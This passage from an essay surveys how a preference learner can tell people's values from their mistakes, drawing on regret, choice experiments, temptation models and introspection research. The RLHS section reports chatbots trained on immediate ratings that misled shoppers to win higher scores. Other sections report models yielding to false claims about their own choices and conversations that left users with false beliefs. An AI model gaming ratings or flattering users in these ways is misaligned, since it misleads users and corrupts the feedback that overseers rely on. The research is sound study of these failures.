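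*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* takes a position in between. Harry Potter does not physically exist, but people can have beliefs about him and learn more about him. The essay claims that values are fictional in the same sense, and that people learn about their own values only from the reward signals their brains receive. This fits how people talk. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it" is describing a mistaken belief about what she wanted.

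The choice between these views affects how a system should handle errors. If judgements are evidence, the system should estimate how often they are wrong, allow other evidence to outweigh them, and remain somewhat uncertain even after hearing them all. If they are part of a definition, the system's designers must decide which judgements count and how to combine them. The system can then be uncertain about what people would say, but not about whether they would be right.

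Individual judgements are hard to treat as definitions of a person's reward function. Someone may say in the evening that lunch was a mistake and the next morning that it was fine, and if each judgement were final, her reward function would have changed overnight. Even Armstrong, who treats judgements as definitions, wants to know whether a given expression of regret is genuine, which treats it as evidence of something. His view is more plausible for the standard that a system uses to correct individual judgements. Observation alone cannot establish that standard, so both realists and anti-realists have to adopt one because it seems right to them on reflection.

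## Regret and people's verdicts on their own past choices

People mostly judge their own choices in the language of regret, and a sentence such as "I shouldn't have bought that car" can mean several things. Suppose a woman pays $6,000 for a used car that is worth $8,000 to her in working order. Repairing a failed engine would cost $5,000. The engine fails within a month, and she may regret any of three things:

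- The outcome. A mechanic had told her that the engine had a 2% chance of failing. The expected repair cost was therefore $100, against a gain of $2,000, and she would be right to buy again on the same terms. She is just sorry that the engine failed.
- The decision, given what she knew. The mechanic had put the chance at 60%. The expected repair cost was $3,000, more than she stood to gain, so she should have refused. That would be true even if the engine had lasted for years.
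- The way she decided. The seller said that another buyer was coming, so she paid without reading the mechanic's report. If the report said 2%, she made a good purchase by a bad method.

Only regret about the decision or the way of deciding is a rationality judgement. Regret about the outcome can show what a person likes, as in the gift example, but even perfect choices sometimes turn out badly. If she regrets the decision to buy something, an observer should give that purchase less weight as evidence of what she wants. If she regrets deciding in a hurry, the observer should also give less weight to her other hurried purchases, including those that turned out well.

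### Asking people about choices that conflict

Economists can ask about a decision without the outcome getting in the way. They show people two of their own choices that conflict, before anyone knows how the gambles will turn out, and ask whether they want to change either. The classic case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

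| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First problem, option B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second problem, option C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second problem, option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, and on the other eleven tickets A is identical to C and B to D. Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore the tickets on which their options pay the same, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Leonard Savage, the statistician who formulated the principle, violated it when Allais gave him such a problem in 1952. He then changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais disagreed that it was an error, because he thought a guaranteed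 million was a good reason to avoid a risk that one would accept if the odds of winning were poor either way.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put the question to 29 people, using imaginary money. Each person chose, read an argument against their choice, and then chose again. Few changed their answers, and the most common pattern was still to break the principle.

When economists later repeated the test with 147 people and real (much smaller) prizes, many more people changed their minds, but in both directions. At first, 60 people broke the principle and 87 complied with it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to complying, and after reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The number of people breaking the principle went from 60 to 61. Someone who had tried only Savage's argument would have concluded that about half of the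 violations were mistakes, and someone who had tried only Allais's that more than a third of the people who complied had been mistaken.

### Letting people choose the standard

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this problem by having people choose the standard themselves. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

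In the first stage, participants saw six rules for choosing between lotteries, shown with coloured circles instead of particular lotteries. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the relevant choice themselves. They also saw a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A", which hardly anyone has reason to want.

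In the second stage, participants made 33 choices among lotteries that the experimenters had selected to provoke violations of the rules participants had endorsed. In the third, they saw each violation next to the rule it broke. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any answer, original or revised, could determine what they earned. They learned the results only at the end, so they judged their earlier decisions without knowing how the lotteries had turned out.

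About 85% of participants endorsed each rule on average, and about 11% endorsed each reversed rule. Endorsing a rule did not help people to follow it. Those who endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who did not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that was not significant. When participants saw the conflicts, they responded as follows (the few remaining cases changed both or changed their lotteries without removing the conflict):

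| Rule | Violations | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Do not switch because an option you rejected disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Do not switch because a part that both lotteries share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Do not switch because both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
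| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of choice rules are often mistakes. When people removed a conflict between a rule and their lottery choices, they kept the rule and changed the choices 79% of the time. This conclusion rests on the plausible normative assumption that a revised choice expresses a person's preferences better than the original because she knows more when she makes it.

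The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret, because someone who declines to call a choice a mistake has not necessarily endorsed it. The rule in the sixth row was the most popular, endorsed by 90% of people, and breaking it means taking a lottery that is worse by any standard that prefers more money to less. Yet people left almost half of their conflicts with this rule in place. They probably did not want the worse lottery. The three rules with the fewest revisions all involve mixing probabilities, so people may not have understood why their choices broke them. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version of the experiment that gave people more conflicts to review, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 65% at the last.

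### Preference or compliance

People may also revise a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to. The reversed rules provide a check on this, because participants who simply obeyed whatever rule was on the screen would revise towards the reversed rules as readily as towards the real ones. In the laboratory, when participants removed a conflict with a real rule, they kept the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for reversed rules. Some people had endorsed both a rule and its reverse. When they saw the two together and dropped just one, 89% dropped the reversed rule.

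Still, 36% is a lot for rules that the experimenters designed to be unattractive, and a second experiment was less reassuring. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people online and tested only the rule about mixing lotteries. People changed their lottery choices to fit the real rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its reverse in 31%. They attribute this to noisier answers and weaker understanding online. That may be right, but the online revisions are then no evidence that people preferred the real rule.

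The online participants also took a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lotteries to fit the real rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). People who changed their lotteries made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the rule. A quick response can indicate a strong preference. But people may also respond quickly because they trust the rule more than their own judgement, and one participant reported switching back to the rule on exactly the choices that had been hardest to make.

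One way to reduce the pressure is to leave the rule out. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) surveyed people about retirement savings. They presented equivalent investment decisions in different forms, pointed out where people's answers disagreed, and let them reconsider without telling them which principle they had broken. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that people who never see the principle have less information when they revise, so it is less clear that their revised answers are better. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that stating a rule in the abstract and arguing for it in a particular case both involve some "education" or "preaching". More explanation makes people's verdicts better informed, but it also makes it harder to tell whether those verdicts are their own.

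The evidence is strongest for the rules in the first two rows of the table. People changed almost four-fifths of the choices that broke these rules and almost never gave up the rule, although nobody had argued for it. The evidence is much weaker for the Allais pattern, which breaks the rule in the fourth row. Participants revised 55% of those violations, close to the 53% of people who gave way to Savage's argument in the repeat of Slovic and Tversky's test. But nobody presented Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants with Allais's argument.

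### When the verdict comes after the outcome

Outside the laboratory, people usually judge a choice once they know how it turned out. This exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one could have foreseen what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by telling some people how a nineteenth-century war had ended. They rated that ending as having been more likely than people who had not been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

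After her engine fails, the car buyer may remember the mechanic's estimate of a 2% risk as a warning she ignored. She will then say she decided badly when she was only unlucky. Another buyer who ignored a 60% risk and whose engine held will probably say nothing. A system that learns from expressions of regret will therefore collect too many reports of reasonable gambles that failed and too few of foolish ones that turned out well. It could correct for this if it also had a record of what each buyer knew at the time.

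People can also be wrong about what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Aligning to Illusions*, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. When Hall and colleagues reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, people noticed a third to a half of the changes. In later experiments, people's subsequent choices of faces and their voting intentions shifted towards the answers they wrongly believed they had given.

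*Aligning to Illusions* applied the same test to people who rate chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. Four times per person, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant chose an answer explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning. When shown the other, less accurate answer, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

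These figures probably overstate how little people know about their own preferences. The answers were unfamiliar, the stakes were low, and participants agreed with the original raters of the same pairs only 56% of the time (chance would be 50%), so many participants probably had no firm preference to remember. Some participants also noticed more than they said. Nine people who had raised no objections described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some of the reasons people gave fitted the answer they had actually chosen.

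Even so, the result limits what a system can learn from someone defending a choice. If people defend 91% of the choices that were not theirs, and at most 100% of those that were, then a defence multiplies the odds that the choice was theirs by at most 1.1. People tend to defend whatever they seem to have chosen, so an unprompted admission of a mistake should count for more than a defence.

Language models are not an obvious replacement for human raters. In the same paper, 15 models chose between answers and were then calmly told that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could still see the reasons they had written. When the models had stated only their choice, four of the 15 accepted the false report significantly more often, and for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a far larger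 effect, with the median model giving in 91% of the time when the experimenter correctly stated its choice but said that the other answer was much better.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Despite hindsight bias, later verdicts have an advantage over immediate ones, because people who rate advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot being rated can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards chatbots for raising false hopes. In their alternative, hindsight simulation, the user acts on the chatbot's advice, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. Even an imperfect simulation stops the chatbot from improving its rating by making the user more optimistic, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the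 chatbot promised.

The researchers trained small chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could not see the specifications themselves. A larger language model played the shopper and gave the ratings. True benefit was −1 if the shopper bought something without the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. In one set of runs, training on immediate ratings raised the average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true benefit fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings gave an average rating of 0.41 and a true benefit of 0.18.

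They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase had the required feature. They measured regret by whether buyers returned the item.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
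| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart before the outcome, but afterwards the difference was large. Liang and colleagues could measure the true benefit only because they had told participants what to want. Doing so avoids the difficulty Chan and colleagues described in checking an inferred reward function against real people.

The regret in this experiment is mostly about outcomes. A shopper who believed a false claim about resolution made a sensible decision on bad information, so her returning the television is evidence about the chatbot rather than about any bias of hers. That evidence is enough to improve the chatbot's advice. Luck is less of a problem here than in a single verdict, because training averages over many simulated outcomes and a good gamble scores well on average. But this works only if raters score each outcome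 by how good it actually was. A rater with hindsight bias might also mark the chatbot down for failing to predict bad luck. The paper's theoretical guarantee does not cover such a rater, because it assumes noisy rationality.

People also cannot regret missing an option they never hear about. In one simulated conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. He bought the $950 model and knew of no reason to complain, because the simulation revealed only whether the item he bought met his requirement. The researchers report this as a failure of the version of their method that shows raters only part of what happened.

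### Regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar gaps in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves the user with false beliefs, or leads her to make value judgements that are not really her own or to act in ways that do not fit her values. A user's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm, for example when a user repeatedly asks the chatbot to decide whether her partner is a bad person. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying that she regretted following the advice. A language model classified the conversations, and its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

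In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Users showed signs of having acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message a week later seldom returns to the same conversation to say so.

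The comparison with ratings used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average, for all three kinds of harm. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a judgement that was not her own. Some users had sent a romantic partner or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". In the second remark, the user objects to how she decided, because she let someone else speak for her. But many of these messages also ended in rejection or a quarrel, so the regret is partly about the outcome.

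This is weaker evidence than the shopping experiment. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the same person's ratings before and after the consequences, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The low ratings are also partly a result of how the conversations were grouped, because expressions of regret were among the signs that put a conversation in the low-rated groups. The favourable ratings also did not fully carry over into training incentives. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not change the share of such answers much.

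Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings even when there were signs that harm had already happened. Some believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs.

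## Commitments, ideals and people's knowledge of their own weaknesses

Regret comes after a choice, but people also assess their choices before and while making them. Someone who wants fruit more than cake has an ordinary preference between foods. If she also asks her flatmate to lock the cake away, she has made a commitment, a choice that limits her later choices. She would have little reason to do that if she trusted herself with the cake. If she wishes she didn't crave cake, she has an ideal, a kind of meta-preference. If she takes the cake while suspecting it's the wrong choice, she has a doubt. Commitments, ideals and doubts concern the chooser as well as the food, so an observer can use them to learn about her planner.

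### Paying to remove an option

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the standard economic model of commitment. In its example, a woman plans her lunch in the morning. She isn't hungry yet and prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. For now she chooses only the restaurant, so she is choosing between menus. She prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both, whereas a person who never feels temptation judges a menu by its best dish and doesn't mind if it also lists dishes she won't order.

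Her reason may be that she expects to give in, or that she expects to resist but dislike the struggle. How she ranks the restaurant with both dishes against a third, which serves only hamburgers, shows which reason applies. She will prefer the one with both dishes if she expects to resist, but not if she expects to give in. So someone who pays to remove an option may expect to choose well even if it stays, and want only to avoid the effort of resisting it.

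In the model, each dish has a commitment value c, which is how good it is when she can have nothing else, and a temptation value t. At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest c + t. In the morning she values a menu A at

U(A) = max(c + t) − max(t),

where each maximum is over the dishes on the menu. The subtracted term is the pull of the most tempting dish. Suppose c is 5 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, and t is 0 and 2. At lunch she picks the vegetarian dish, by 5 to 4. The menu with both dishes is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her, which is less than the 5 for the vegetarian dish alone and more than the 2 for the hamburger alone. If the hamburger's temptation value rises to 4, she picks the hamburger, by 6 to 5, and the menu with both is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the hamburger alone.

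Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, asked what a machine could learn about such a person, using the example of a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but occasionally eats them. A robot that treats each lapse as a preference might try to help by moving the biscuits to the kitchen table.

The robot cannot correct its mistake by watching the dieter eat, because what people consume depends only on the total c + t. Any other way of dividing the same totals predicts the same meals. In the lunch example, the totals are 5 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger. They would be the same if c were 2 for the vegetarian dish and 3 for the hamburger, with t at 3 and 1, but then the woman would really want the hamburger and be tempted by the vegetables. Milli's theorem is that for any record of consumption choices, some division of the totals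 fits the record and exactly reverses the ranking of commitment values. (Her printed proof has a sign error, but the argument works once it is corrected.) This is the mirror-image problem again, and both planners are sane, as they were in Alice's poker hand.

Comparisons between menus do separate the explanations:

| How she ranks the menus | What she wants in the morning | What she eats when both are on offer | Her situation |
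|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian only = both > hamburger only | Vegetarian dish | Vegetarian dish | No conflict |
| Vegetarian only > both > hamburger only | Vegetarian dish | Vegetarian dish | Resists the hamburger |
| Vegetarian only > both = hamburger only | Vegetarian dish | Hamburger | Gives in to the hamburger |
| Hamburger only = both > vegetarian only | Hamburger | Hamburger | No conflict |

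In the two remaining cases vegetables tempt her and she either resists them or gives in.

The method also needs fewer questions than the number of possible menus suggests. Ten dishes make 1,023 menus, but in this model the value of a menu depends on at most two dishes, the one she would eat and the one that tempts her most. The menus therefore fall into at most 55 groups, and she values all the menus within a group equally. For n dishes, Milli's algorithm recovers the whole ranking of menus with a number of comparisons that grows as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

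Milli proved these results and ran a small simulation, but did not test the method on people. The method assumes that people foresee their temptations, but they often don't. A woman who wrongly expects no craving will say that she doesn't mind having hamburgers on the menu. The learner would still infer her morning preference from her choice of the vegetarian restaurant over the hamburger restaurant, but it would wrongly predict what she eats.

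The model also implies that combining two menus never produces one worse than both. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this fails if temptations add up, as when someone can resist crisps or chocolate but not the two together. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* similarly objects that this restriction rules out plausible kinds of temptation. If temptations add up, a menu's value no longer depends on just two dishes, and Milli's shortcut is no longer justified.

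### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order desire" for a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. He used "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, but does not want to take it.

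Frankfurt also described three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. The willing addict is glad of his craving. The wanton doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, so their behaviour looks the same, but only the unwilling addict gives an observer grounds to discount it. The philosopher Gary Watson objected a few years later that a desire about other desires is still only a desire, and that being about them doesn't give it authority over them. Anyone who wants a machine to favour the unwilling addict's volition over his craving has to make the normative assumption that the volition has this authority.

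Armstrong makes that assumption explicitly in his essay *Learning (meta-)preferences*. His rough proposal starts from the reward function Rr that best explains what a person does and subtracts a bias term B, so that R = Rr − B. Something belongs in B only if the person herself would, at some level, disown it. She might disown an influence on her decisions, such as prejudice or worry, or want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time. By default, higher-order preferences overrule lower-order ones.

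Armstrong illustrates the levels with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he orders apple. When the waitress returns to say there is also cherry, he says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people would not want to choose like this, and would endorse a rule that the availability of an option they don't take should not affect their choice. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, breaks the same rule, because she would take a smaller slice if someone removed the largest. She would defend her choice, and Armstrong represents this defence as a preference, one level higher, for good manners over the rule. He allows only one more level above that.

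An advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to give the machine a list of biases. Someone who has never heard of anchoring may still want arbitrary numbers not to affect what she pays, and that general wish is enough to put anchoring in B. But if a person is proud of a prejudice, it doesn't count as a bias in this sense, however badly it serves her. Armstrong also leaves open how much weight a meta-preference should have. For example, a person may want to stop procrastinating, but not if she would also lose her imagination.

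Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried a much simpler version with real people. They asked 898 people to rate, on 100-point scales, how much they actually wanted to read each of a set of news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models on these answers to predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people, choosing either the one the person was predicted to actually want most, the one the person was predicted to ideally want most, or one at random.

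The relevant comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had declined it, and then rate the experience on a seven-point scale.

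| | Article matched actual preferences | Article matched ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. So a recommender that learned only from clicks would have picked the articles that left people feeling worse off.

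The results are less decisive than they look, because asking whether an article made someone better off is close to asking about her ideals again. A person who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably say that doing so did her good, even if she never saves more. The answers about payment and future use are harder to explain this way, but nobody had to pay, and the difference in future use was small. Someone can also rate finance tips as closer to her ideals and still be content to have read about the scandal, so an ideal rating doesn't show that she thinks reading about it was a mistake.

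### Doubt at the moment of choice

Economists use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for a person's doubt about whether her choice is the best one for her. This differs from uncertainty about the outcome. A gambler can have no idea whether a ticket will win and still be sure that it is worth $5 to her.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked 500 people what guaranteed payment they would value as much as a given lottery ticket. They also asked how certain people were that the ticket was worth that amount to them, give or take 50 cents. People expressed some doubt about 83% of their valuations.

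The more doubt people had, the less they responded to the odds. When they had no doubt, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of winning raised their valuation by about 7% of the prize on average. At 50% doubt, the same rise added about 4% of the prize. With a $20 prize, going from no doubt to 50% doubt lowers the average valuation of a 90% chance by about $3.50 and raises that of a 10% chance by about $1.80.

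People overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certainties. Some economists treat this as a taste, but Enke and Graeber conclude that it comes from the difficulty of the problem. When people had no doubt, their median valuation showed almost none of this pattern. The researchers also tested their explanation by making some lotteries harder to understand, for example by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11)%. People then had more doubts, and their valuations responded even less to the odds.

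A learner that assumes noisy rationality could use reported doubt to set a separate β for each choice instead of one for everybody. There is some support for this, since people who had more doubt gave answers that were further apart when the same lottery came up twice, although the correlation was a modest 0.27. However, the learner would have to do more than lower β. Doubt also pulled valuations towards the middle of the range, so the errors did not cancel out and the learner would need to correct for them.

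People's doubts may also show which choices they are willing to revise. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Some of what looks like impatience may therefore be confusion about how to compare money now with money later. But nervous people might also follow bad advice more readily.

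All this helps only if people have doubts about the choices they get wrong. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, using 15 problems that have a known best answer and that many people get wrong. People solved only 28% correctly. After each problem, a group of 334 people also said how likely their answer was to be the best one. Their average confidence was 76% when they were right and 64% when they were wrong, and they were overconfident on average on all 15 problems.

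How well confidence separated the people who were right from the people who were wrong depended heavily on the problem:

| Problem | Typical error | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Forgetting that an extreme result is partly luck | −0.13 |
| Tax at the margin | Using the average rate instead of the rate on the next dollar | Negative |
| Correlated reports | Counting the same information twice | About zero |
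| Updating on evidence | Misjudging which urn a coloured ball came from | About zero |
| Compound interest | Underestimating how fast savings grow | Clearly positive |
| Coin flips | Thinking that tails is "due" after several heads | 0.39 |

The correlation between confidence and accuracy was negative for six of the 15 problems, but statistically significant for only two of those six, regression to the mean and the tax problem. On those two, a learner that trusted the more confident people would have done worse than one that ignored confidence. Enke and colleagues asked 38 researchers, mostly behavioural economists, to predict the results, and the researchers consistently overestimated how well confidence would track accuracy.

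Enke and colleagues suggest that people's confidence stops indicating whether they are right when a problem has a wrong answer that feels right. On the problems about correlated reports and urns, about half of all responses were the same answer, and confidence didn't indicate who was right. On the compound interest problem, answers were more scattered, and people who were wrong tended to be less confident. This explanation rests on only nine problems, and they call it tentative. If it is right, the shared errors that a preference learner is most likely to mistake for preferences are also the ones people don't doubt.

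We can learn little about temptation from the experiment, because Enke and colleagues deliberately left out biases such as favouring the present. They did so because there is no agreed right answer to how much someone should want a hamburger now. A person who is poor at spotting her errors in probability may still know that she shouldn't keep biscuits in the house.

### How well people know why they chose

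Doubt is a sign that a choice may be wrong, but it doesn't show why. A learner would gain more if people could also say what had influenced them, as in "I paid too much attention to the kitchen and not enough to the commute".

The best-known case against relying on such reports is a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its examples, people who had memorised word pairs including "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices, and instead explain them using general theories about what usually makes someone choose a detergent. An outsider with the same theories would give much the same explanation. If that is true, a person's own assessment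 of why a choice went wrong is no more informative than a third party's.

Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett tested how far this applies to everyday choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Across five studies, people chose between options with several attributes, as when someone compares homes to rent. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had decided, such as whether they had taken a shortcut. Morris and colleagues fitted a computational model to the choices and compared it with the reports.

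The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants identified their method completely correctly, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

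The two sets of findings are compatible. In the newer studies, people were deliberately comparing the attributes that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were influenced by a position on a table or a word learned earlier, which nobody would think of as a reason. People may therefore report accurately on the considerations they weighed but not on influences they never noticed.

Accuracy may also vary between kinds of choice. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people choose between foods that differed in nine attributes. Only 12.9% listed the same top attributes as their choices implied. But each person made just 27 choices, which is not many for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch is probably noise in the estimates.

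Even a perfectly accurate report of this kind describes how someone chose, not how she should have chosen. If the learner can already estimate the weights she used, it learns nothing new when she correctly says that she gave the kitchen twice as much weight as the commute. Her opinion that this was too much would be useful, but the studies by Morris and colleagues did not test such opinions.

### When the ideal is the mistake

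A person's commitments and ideals are most useful to a learner if they reflect what she really wants. A man whose church taught him that it is shameful to love other men might pay for software that blocks dating sites, wish that he did not want men, and have no doubt that he is right to avoid them. A learner that took this at face value would classify love as his temptation and solitude as his preference, and would help him stay alone.

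Many people would say that the learner had it backwards. They would agree with Milli's reversed ranking, in which he values love and is tempted by solitude. Comparing menus does not reveal this, because the method assumes that he is free of temptation when he chooses the menu. That assumption is reasonable for hunger, which is absent in the morning, but he still feels shame in the morning when he renews the software.

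Shame can even make a person remove an option she admires. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a charity collector gives up the chance to donate. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this choice implies that she is tempted to give. That may be true if she finds it hard to say no and can't afford to donate. But she may instead believe she ought to give, not want to, and cross the road to avoid the embarrassment of refusing.

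Another interpretation is that neither side of the man is mistaken. In a model the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955, a person's preferences change between planning and acting, as if she had two selves in conflict. Removing the tempting option then helps one self at the expense of the other. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a person who always gives in to temptation behaves identically in Strotz's model and in theirs, so we cannot tell from her choices whether a commitment protects her from an error or lets one part of her overrule another.

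Asking for reasons would help. A gambler who blocks betting sites can cite the rent money he lost, which he regrets losing at any hour of the day. The man may be able to cite only what others would think of him, or his own disgust. A learner could also ask whether he would still want the software if nobody could find out, or whether he is glad he learned to feel this way.

None of these questions is neutral, though. Many people learned to be honest partly because their parents made them ashamed of lying, and few would call honesty a bias for that reason. So an ideal's origin in shame is a reason to examine it, but not enough to reject it. His later regrets would be evidence too, especially if he came to regret the years alone more than the lapses. But his values might have changed by then. If he approves of his shame at every level at which anyone asks him, nothing he says about himself will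 identify it as the problem. A friend who has seen how happy he is on the evenings when he lapses may be better placed to judge.

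## How people tell others' preferences from their mistakes

Such a friend would have to judge which of the man's choices express what he wants, and she would do so without any special method. Psychologists call the human ability to attribute beliefs, wants and errors to people "theory of mind". According to one influential account, people do this by reasoning backwards. An observer has a rough idea of how wants and beliefs lead to actions, so when she sees an action, she looks for the wants and beliefs that would best explain it.

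Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 10% chance that he came for anchovies and a 90% chance that he came for tuna. Suppose also that he is sure to take this can if he wants anchovies, and takes it by mistake 5% of the time if he wants tuna. After she sees him take it, Bayes' rule raises the chance that he wants anchovies to 69% (0.10 against 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045). But if she knows that he hates anchovies, and so starts with a 1% chance that he came for them, the chance that he has made a mistake is 83%.

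The friend gets an answer only because she considers so few explanations. She doesn't consider that Ben might hate anchovies, know exactly what is in the can and always buy what he hates. Watching him shop could not rule this out. The account therefore describes the normative assumptions people make about each other, without showing that those assumptions are correct. It also doesn't require people to do the calculations. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a model of how observers work out someone's motives from ambiguous choices, specifies only the problem an observer has to solve and allows that real observers may take shortcuts.

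People also infer what someone wants from other things that person wants. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone values. In his formula, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the value it gains or loses by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. If having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 8%, being vaccinated is worth 12 to her. If she believes that it makes no difference to her risk, it is worth nothing, and she will skip it to avoid the needle. An observer who is sure that Miriam doesn't want the flu can explain the missed appointment by a false belief rather than a wish to be ill.

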